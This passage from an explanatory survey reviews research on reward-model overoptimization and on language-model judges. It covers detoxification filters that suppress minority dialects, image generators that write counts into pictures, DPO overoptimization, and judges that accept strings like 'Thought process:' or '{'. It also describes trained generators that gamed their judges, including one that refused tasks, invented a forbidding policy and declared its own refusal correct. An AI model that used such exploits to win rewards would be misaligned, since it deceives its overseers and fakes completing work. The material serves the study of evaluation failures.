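Lambert describes a different check, by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized a generator against one model and tested it on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer raised scores on the second. This check doesn't need an artificial gold standard, but two models trained on halves of the same data probably share many blind spots, so it may also detect the problem late.

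A curve of average scores also doesn't show what the exploiting outputs look like, since a falling gold score could mean padding, flattery or nonsense. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, agreement with the user and fabricated reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

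### Toxicity filters and missing voices

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from producing toxic text. Their main scorer was Perspective API, a classifier that was built for online comments and estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. They filtered the training data by Perspective's score, rejected drafts that a second classifier flagged, and steered the model's internal state away from predicted toxicity, all without reinforcement learning.

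With all three methods combined, the chance that the classifier scored at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters also found the text less toxic, and their average ratings fell roughly in step with the classifier's, so real toxicity did not get worse as the score improved.

After strong intervention, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 did not seem toxic to human raters. With the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might mostly have removed more harmless text like this.

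Welbl and colleagues measured loss, which is higher when real text is less probable under the model. The original model had almost the same loss on text about male and female actors, but after filtering, loss was higher on text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the original model already had higher loss on the African-American English tweets.

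*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern using perplexity, another measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

These errors are the opposite of the one about the kettle. The classifier underrated good text, and the generator became less likely to produce it. A false alarm wastes one draft when a shop only filters drafts, but when the generator learns from the scores, false alarms can remove a whole subject from its output.

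Average measures can easily miss this. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) by at most −(log ε)/n per token. A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about actresses would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token.

### Image generators that wrote the answer

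In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow its prompts more closely. LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, described each picture, and a second program computed the reward by measuring how similar the description was to the prompt.

Most of the improvement was real. Pictures of animals playing chess or washing dishes matched their prompts much better after training. Training on other prompts also helped the generator with "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had never managed before. The pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, or that drawings of such scenes were more common than photographs in the original training data.

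When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One picture shows eight turtles under the garbled words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of how many animals there were, so the generator could get the reward without drawing the right number. Researchers already knew that written words could fool image models, but here ordinary training against the score produced the attack without anyone designing it.

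The problem can be mild, as another of their tests shows. Black and colleagues trained on four prompts with ImageReward, a model of human preferences about images, and checked the results with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the predictor's scores began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, which they judged "not severe or unreasonably fast". For their main examples, they avoided overoptimization by looking at the images and choosing the last version before quality began to decline.

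### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but it fits a scorer implicitly, so the generator may still have something to exploit. A response's implied score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained generator to its probability under the original. The generator and the scorer are therefore the same network, and training raises the score of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

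Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested direct preference optimization and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each at seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. Their reference measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

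With all three methods, allowing more KL divergence first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Models with looser KL limits typically did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse before finishing a single pass.

With win rates in place of gold scores, the reinforcement learning law fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. These results support the claim that performance rises and then falls as d increases much more strongly than they support either formula.

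Model size mattered more than it did for Gao and colleagues. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. One possible reason is that enlarging the generator here also enlarges the implicit scorer. Smaller models also relied more on length, but correcting for length didn't remove the hump.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the weakness with a prompt that has three possible answers. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. A generator that splits its output equally between A and B minimizes the training loss, and so does one that always produces C. Real preference data also leaves nearly all possible responses unrated, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine how the generator distributes the remaining probability.

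For direct preference optimization and SLiC, the implicit scorer's accuracy at telling chosen responses from rejected ones was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries, so developers would have needed a measure from outside training to know when to stop. The experiment used GPT-4 as that measure, but GPT-4 is itself a language model and makes its own errors as a judge.

### Tests on current models

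The founding experiment used GPT-3 models, so we can learn little about current systems from its exact constants. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-standard design with newer models. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

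They wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In a simplified model where quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain over the starting generator can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm, sets the limit. Once KL divergence passes the logarithm, further optimization has no more information about quality to draw on and risks exploiting errors. They therefore recommend letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

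In the experiments, the best gold score rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95% or more when random noise flipped a third of them. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. Under either fit, returns diminish steeply. Under the √log M fit, increasing M from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion would raise the best gold score only as much as increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

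Aouad and colleagues got similar results with exponential reweighting, the rule behind soft best-of-n. Soft best-of-n approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their results support the idea of a peak limited by data. But they did not train any generators or have people rate the outputs, so the results don't show how quickly quality falls during real training.

True reward doesn't always rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how errors relate to quality.

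Quality can even keep rising while a blind spot grows. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot controllers optimized against a reward model that judges images. Task success increased, and so did one kind of failure. The simulator recorded both independently of the reward, and the problem was visible in the separate count of that failure but not in the overall success rate.

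## What language-model judges wrongly accept, and which errors a generator finds

Unlike a reward model, a language-model judge can apply a standard written in its prompt, so it is quick to set up. But operators who pick the same popular model also get the same errors, many of which researchers have catalogued.

### Familiar biases

Judges tend to give higher marks to answers that are longer, sound confident, or are written in a style close to the judge's own. When they compare two answers, they often favour the one in a particular position, such as the first.

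A generator can exploit some of these biases more easily than others. It can learn to write at length and sound confident, but it can't control where its answer appears in a comparison, and an operator can cancel much of the position bias by running each comparison in both orders. If the generator and judge come from the same model family, the judge's bias towards its own style may inflate the generator's scores even before training.

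Judges also differ in how biased they are. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two models' scores with those of human raters. GPT-4o tended to score texts written by language models above texts written by people, and in one case its scores correlated negatively with the human ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the raters much more closely. In software, Wahi found that judges gave too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that a reader can find only by working out how the code will run.

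### A constant reply and a lone colon

Some judging errors are large enough to make the content of an answer irrelevant. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", which gives the same reply to every instruction, on three benchmarks that were popular at the time for ranking chatbots. All three used a language model as the judge. The researchers wrote the reply without using the benchmarks' own instructions. It had a win rate of 86.5% on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, after the benchmark's correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

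Those scores would have ranked a program that answers no questions among the top models. But people crafted its reply to deceive the judge, and nobody trained a generator, so the result is evidence of a blind spot, not of drift.

Much simpler text can fool a judge, even one that is given the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response was correct. They used ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:".

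Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer between 67% and 91% of the time, depending on which of five question sets was used. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 accepted it on 37.3%. Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder collection. Averaged over all ten strings and five sets, the false-positive rates were 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 and 6.0% for o1.

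An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because on real answers GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, with 1 as perfect), and Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.88. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest had the lowest false-positive rate but hardly agreed with human verdicts, and the rate was higher at 32 and 72 billion parameters than at 7 and 14 billion. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and showed only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero.

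These rates show how often judges accept the strings when researchers submit them, so they don't show drift. Zhao and colleagues found the flaw in a way that comes closer, when one of their training runs collapsed. The generator was producing little except such openers, in responses of fewer than 30 tokens, and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. This looks like drift, but it is a single run that wasn't designed to measure drift.

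### High marks for nonsense

Judges may be easier to mislead about literary quality than about arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times. In the plainest version, a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, until almost no meaning was left.

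The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One text they rated highly contained the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". When Heilig added similar nonsense to an argument, the models sometimes rated the argument higher and sometimes lower. The article gives no average ratings, so the size of the effect is hard to assess. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who took no part in the work, doubted that people are so different from the models.

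*What is Good?* (2026) complicates the idea that these judges reward fancy words. It weakened literary passages one feature at a time and had two models rate the results. The ratings depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary. Both findings could be right, because replacing good words with dull ones in a well-made passage is a different test from adding ornate words to a plain one. Heilig's most extreme texts had also lost their ordinary sentence structure. The two models' stated reasons did not always match their scores, so asking a judge why it liked something is a poor way to find its blind spots.

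Heilig wrote the test sentences, so the experiment measures only what the models score highly and doesn't test his separate claim about GPT-5's own prose. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. After Heilig described a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them.

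### Exposure

A list of flaws like these doesn't tell the shop which one its generator will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict it before training starts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a flawed pattern only if the generator sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = production rate × false-positive rate for that pattern.

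Multiplying this by the number of outputs in a training step gives the number of rewarded examples of the pattern to expect per step.

Suppose the shop trains its generator on 256 descriptions per step and rewards every description that the judge passes. The rates below are invented.

| Flawed pattern | Generator produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
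| Invented test results | 1.5% | 60% | 0.90% | 2.3 |
| "The best in its class" | 4.0% | 10% | 0.40% | 1.0 |
| A lone "{" | 0.2% | 95% | 0.19% | 0.5 |

The invented tests collect more than twice as many rewards as either the bracket or the superlatives. An audit of the judge alone would miss this because the bracket would look like the biggest problem, and a reading of the generator's drafts alone would miss it because the superlatives would.

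Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by training a small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The reward was a judge's verdict on whether the generator's answer matched the reference answer. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually correct, but its results did not affect training. The researchers watched for 14 flawed patterns, including the lone "{", "Thought process:", random characters, fake system messages and bare assertions that the answer was correct.

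Only 19 of the starting generator's 174,760 responses fit any of the patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore "seeded" the patterns by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with flawed strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and together the patterns made up about a quarter. They trained three versions of the generator and rotated these doses so that every pattern received every dose once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three versions while the production rate changed, so the researchers could test whether production rate affects the outcome.

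Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each string on 471 problems, and how often each version of the generator produced each pattern in 4,000 samples per difficulty level. They then did 36 main runs, each lasting 300 steps of 256 responses. Of these, 24 tested four judges with all three versions of the generator on both hard and easy problems, 9 tested three other judges on hard problems only, and 3 used a generator without seeding. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

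The generator exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest production rate in only 2. In 5 runs it ranked first on neither rate, like the invented tests in the table.

Exposure had a smaller advantage over false-positive rate alone on the easier question of whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, ranking by exposure placed an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ranking by false-positive rate alone.

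A judge's accuracy on real answers did not reliably predict how safe it was. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was 97.9% accurate on the generator's real answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on only 13%. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Newer judges weren't reliably safer either. Of two judges released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each tested string on at most 1.5%.

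The twelve correct predictions out of twelve are limited evidence, because those runs started from only three versions of the generator. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each from its own version, with two planted patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the production rate predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

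They also simulated a patch by repeating four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted the winning pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had won before. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

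### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

No run on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some patterns had several times the exposure that had been enough for exploitation on hard problems. The reason is the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the generator writes a group of responses, eight in this experiment, and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that response.

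When rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one of the eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets 0.54. An accepted "{" is therefore reinforced more strongly on a problem the generator rarely solves than on an easy one, where the judge also accepts several correct answers. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems.

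Because rejections also affect training, a pattern becomes more common overall only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the generator's average response. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 60% will become more common if the average acceptance rate is 20%, but less common if the average is 65%. In the shop's table, the judge accepts superlatives 10% of the time. If it accepts 20% of all descriptions, training will make superlatives rarer, despite their exposure.

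Something like this explains the one patched run in which exposure predicted the wrong winner. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% of all responses it accepted at the start, and the pattern never became common. A refined score that subtracts the average acceptance rate predicted as many winners as exposure did, and was better at identifying the patterns that didn't become common on easy problems. But the hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

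### When exploitation starts, and what replaces it

If a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the number of steps required is that number divided by the rewards per step. Onset time should then be inversely proportional to exposure. If 400 rewards were required, the shop's invented tests would take hold after about 174 steps and the lone bracket after more than 800.

The measurements came close to this rule. With exposure x expressed as rewarded responses per step, Lyu and colleagues fitted the step t at which exploitation first appeared as

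log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x.

An exposure of 2 gives an onset at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives one at about step 68. The exploited patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards by onset, so the number of rewards needed is only roughly constant. Each reward also makes the pattern more common, so further rewards come faster. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which was still within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

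The prediction covers only which pattern the generator exploits first. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern with the higher exposure had the lower false-positive rate. The generator exploited that pattern first in all four runs, but in three of them it began exploiting the other pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and by step 300 the second pattern had replaced the first.

Averages also explain this. Once invented tests fill the shop's output, the judge accepts about 60% of everything it sees, so another invented test no longer scores above its group's average. A lone bracket, which the judge accepts 95% of the time, still does, and it can take over as long as the generator occasionally produces one. In the fourth run, the generator had stopped producing the pattern with the higher false-positive rate, so the original exploit remained dominant. Exposure matters most at the beginning,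 and the false-positive rate matters more once one exploit dominates.

### No exploitation without seeding

The three runs with an unseeded generator showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though the conditions favored it. Lyu and colleagues used hard problems and the most vulnerable of their first four judges, which the generator exploited in all three matching runs with seeding. In a further unseeded run, against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the generator produced 5 flawed strings in 76,800 responses, and none of the patterns became common.

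Seeding small amounts of a pattern usually didn't lead generators to exploit it either. In the runs with the first four judges, generators exploited none of the patterns seeded at 0.3%. They exploited the seeded pattern in 2 of 112 combinations of run and pattern at 1.2%, and in 7 of 112 at 4%. The trend fits the theory but just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

So a judge can have obvious, well-known flaws that a generator trained against it doesn't exploit. In these runs, the generator exploited the flaws only after the researchers had taught it to. A table of false-positive rates therefore may not predict which errors a generator will find.

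It is less clear how far this reassurance extends. Before seeding, all 14 patterns together would have produced fewer than 0.03 rewarded responses per step, even if a judge had accepted every one. For a pattern that rare, the fitted formula predicts onset after more than 10,000 steps. That extrapolates far beyond the data, but it means the theory predicts no onset within 300 steps, so seeing none reveals little about a run 40 times as long. A generator may also pick up the patterns by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which exploits made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues do not report any deliberate planting in their training run that collapsed.

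The unseeded runs could also detect only the 14 patterns on the list. Their judges had the reference answer, so an ordinary wrong solution usually failed. Many judges don't have a reference answer, including the shop's judge, which has no list of correct kettle descriptions.

### Fluent wrong answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained generators against judges that were given a maths problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. The generators were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang had first fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and stayed unchanged. The reward measured how strongly a judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 pairings of generator and judge, with two to four runs each.

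Exploitation appeared within a few dozen steps in most pairings, although nobody seeded anything here. High exposure may explain this. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, about three-quarters of the smaller generator's first training answers were wrong, and the judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers, so accepted wrong answers made up about a fifth of the output from the start. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 0.75% was exploited.

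The answers that fooled the judges looked like honest attempts. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The larger generator calculated all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution. In a sample of 220 answers that had fooled a judge, the first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28). Self-play experiments have also produced persuasive wrong answers like these.

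Wang did not find generators exploiting the judges' supposed bias toward longer answers. In nearly every pairing, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, accepted wrong answers averaged 124 tokens and rejected ones averaged 146.

### How deep exploitation goes

Wang needed a measure that didn't count a judge's initial errors as exploitation. If FPR₀ is the false-positive rate at the start and FPR the current one, the "fooled fraction" is

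h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀).

The fooled fraction, h, is zero at the start and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. For example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 26.5% to 86% gives a fooled fraction of 0.81. Wang averaged h over steps 101 to 150 and called the result the plateau.

AUC measures the judge's initial quality as the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the results for the smaller generator, which solved 33% of the held-out test problems before this training.

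| Judge | AUC at start | Steps until h reaches 0.3 | Plateau | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |

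Better judges, as measured by AUC, tended to have lower plateaus. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is wider because the pairings share judges and generators. Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but size alone doesn't determine it, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus from 0.37 to 0.85.

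### What sets the pace

Wang's comparisons suggest that how quickly a generator learns to fool its judge depends on the judge's own quality and hardly on the generator's ability. The alternative explanation is that the speed depends on the gap in ability between them, so a judge far ahead of its generator should take longer to fool. Wang chose pairings in advance to separate the two explanations. The gap was wider between the smaller generator and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge than between the larger generator and the 7-billion-parameter one, so if the gap set the speed, the first pairing should have taken at least as long. It reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the other pairing took about 90. A second comparison also supported the explanation based on the judge's quality.

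These comparisons count against the gap view but don't establish the alternative. Over all 12 pairings, neither the gap nor the judge's AUC clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation, and Wang could not separate the two statistically. One extra pairing, with a judge smaller than its generator, showed no sign of a gap effect. But that judge solved the problems about as well as the generator did, so the pairing barely tested a weak judge against a strong generator.

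An attempt to predict the results for new judges was inconclusive too. Wang screened eight statistics available before training and chose the one that best matched the earlier results. It measured how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with the judge's score. On three new judges, this statistic ranked two of the three pairs correctly by plateau, while plain AUC ranked all three correctly. Random guessing puts three judges in the right order one time in six, so the test could not show which statistic is better.

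### Did the judge prevent learning?

In every pairing of judge and generator where Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judge accepted a growing share of the generator's answers to the test problems. With the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller generator, that share rose from 57% to 91%. But average accuracy on those problems never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level in any pairing, and it fell under the weaker judges.

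Accuracy on the training problems rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings that Wang checked, the generator had mostly become more consistent rather than more capable. Training answers are random samples from the generator, and these moved closer to the answers it already favoured. Wang's test instead used the most probable next word at each step, and the accuracy of those answers did not detectably improve.

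Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training was too short for the generators to learn more, so Wang repeated the recipe with a reward for correct answers. After 150 steps, the larger generator's accuracy on 500 test problems had risen by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge's reward was what had kept it from improving. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Its losses in accuracy can be attributed to them, because at step 150 it still solved 32% of the problems when rewarded for correct answers, but only 2% when trained against the smallest OLMo-2 judge.

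## Training against language-model judges

In maths, researchers can catch a judge's mistakes by checking its scores against exact answers. Most experiments on essays, medical advice and product descriptions, which have no exact answers, check the training judge against a stronger language model instead. These results are harder to interpret because the stronger model may make the same mistakes.

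### Refusals that earned top marks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-standard design of Gao and colleagues with current language-model judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It marked about 164,000 responses to everyday instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its marks. They used these smaller judges to train three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The gold judge then marked the generators' answers to 1,000 new instructions, and these marks were the reference measure.

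Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, mostly after learning to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that put 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 9 gave a reward of 8.3, so a generator could raise its reward with a change too small to alter the judge's final score.

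Most generators trained against judges that didn't reason eventually reached the top score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty at any of four strengths prevented it. But with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that had been trained to imitate the gold judge, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

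A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict which of these would happen. The table shows agreement on 738 test responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
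| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The gold score rose without the answers getting better. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a generator based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they all followed the same pattern. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the generator refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, a note saying the response had correctly refused, and a made-up policy that forbade essays, word counts and advice about habits.

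The gold judge gave this a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, called the refusal correct and found nothing adversarial in the text. The researchers had already instructed it to check for adversarial content, because similar tricks had turned up in preliminary runs. They rewrote the prompt several more times to target this routine, but the routine still fooled the judge.

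GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also often preferred the Llama generator's answers. It is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, where it compares each answer with one from a baseline model. On the benchmark's 250 creative writing prompts, the Llama generator had a win rate of 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On 500 harder prompts, such as programming and maths problems, its win rate was 39.1%. Another Llama generator, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, won 90.8% on the creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones. It inserted false end-of-file marks, praised its own answers and invented extra requirements that those answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake the invented requirements for the user's and penalized the other answer for missing them.

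This undermines the gold judge as well as the benchmark. Two judges that mark the same text are marking the same quality q, so with s = q + e the difference between their marks is

s_training − s_gold = e_training − e_gold.

If both judges overrate a refusal by 8 points, their scores don't differ, just as they wouldn't if both were right. Like the proxies of Gao and colleagues, the successful reasoning judges could inherit the gold judge's mistakes, and they had copied its reasoning as well as its scores. Training a generator against them therefore indirectly trained it against the gold judge, which was then no longer an independent check.

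The extreme result came from one base model. Generators built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on Arena-Hard. Their gold scores also rose, but without human ratings it is unclear how much of the rise reflects real improvement.

### Self-play with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, went back to maths for a measure of accuracy that no judge could influence. In each round, a single model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization. Zhou measured accuracy with an exact check of the final answers and kept this check hidden from the model.

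After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, on average over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained roughly flat.

Zhou kept accuracy this low deliberately. Models of this size solve most such problems when they can reason step by step, but Zhou switched this off and asked for a final answer with a brief trace, which left plenty of wrong answers for training to work on. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so it has less room to grow when the generator is accurate. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model started at an accuracy of 0.836 and the gap after self-play was only 0.086, though that figure comes from a single run. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time,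 the judge's pass rate ended slightly below accuracy.

The experiment comes close to the full test for drift because it includes a control. Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact answers. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Preference training by itself therefore didn't cause the inflation.

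Since the generator and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model, from before the training, mark the wrong answers to 128 of the questions. It accepted 65% of those written before self-play and 89% of those written afterwards. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 93%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the mistakes had become more convincing. The accepted ones were also shorter on average than before, and were neatly set out but contained faulty arithmetic, much like those that fooled the judges in Wang's experiments.

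Drift varied across runs and models. When Zhou ran the same procedure on Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A Llama model that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers drifted less than Qwen.

Selecting outputs had a similar effect without any training. Zhou took 16 programs written for each of 120 coding problems and had the model that wrote them judge which was best. Compared with using a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's approval and the hidden test results from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

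### Errors that fool other judges

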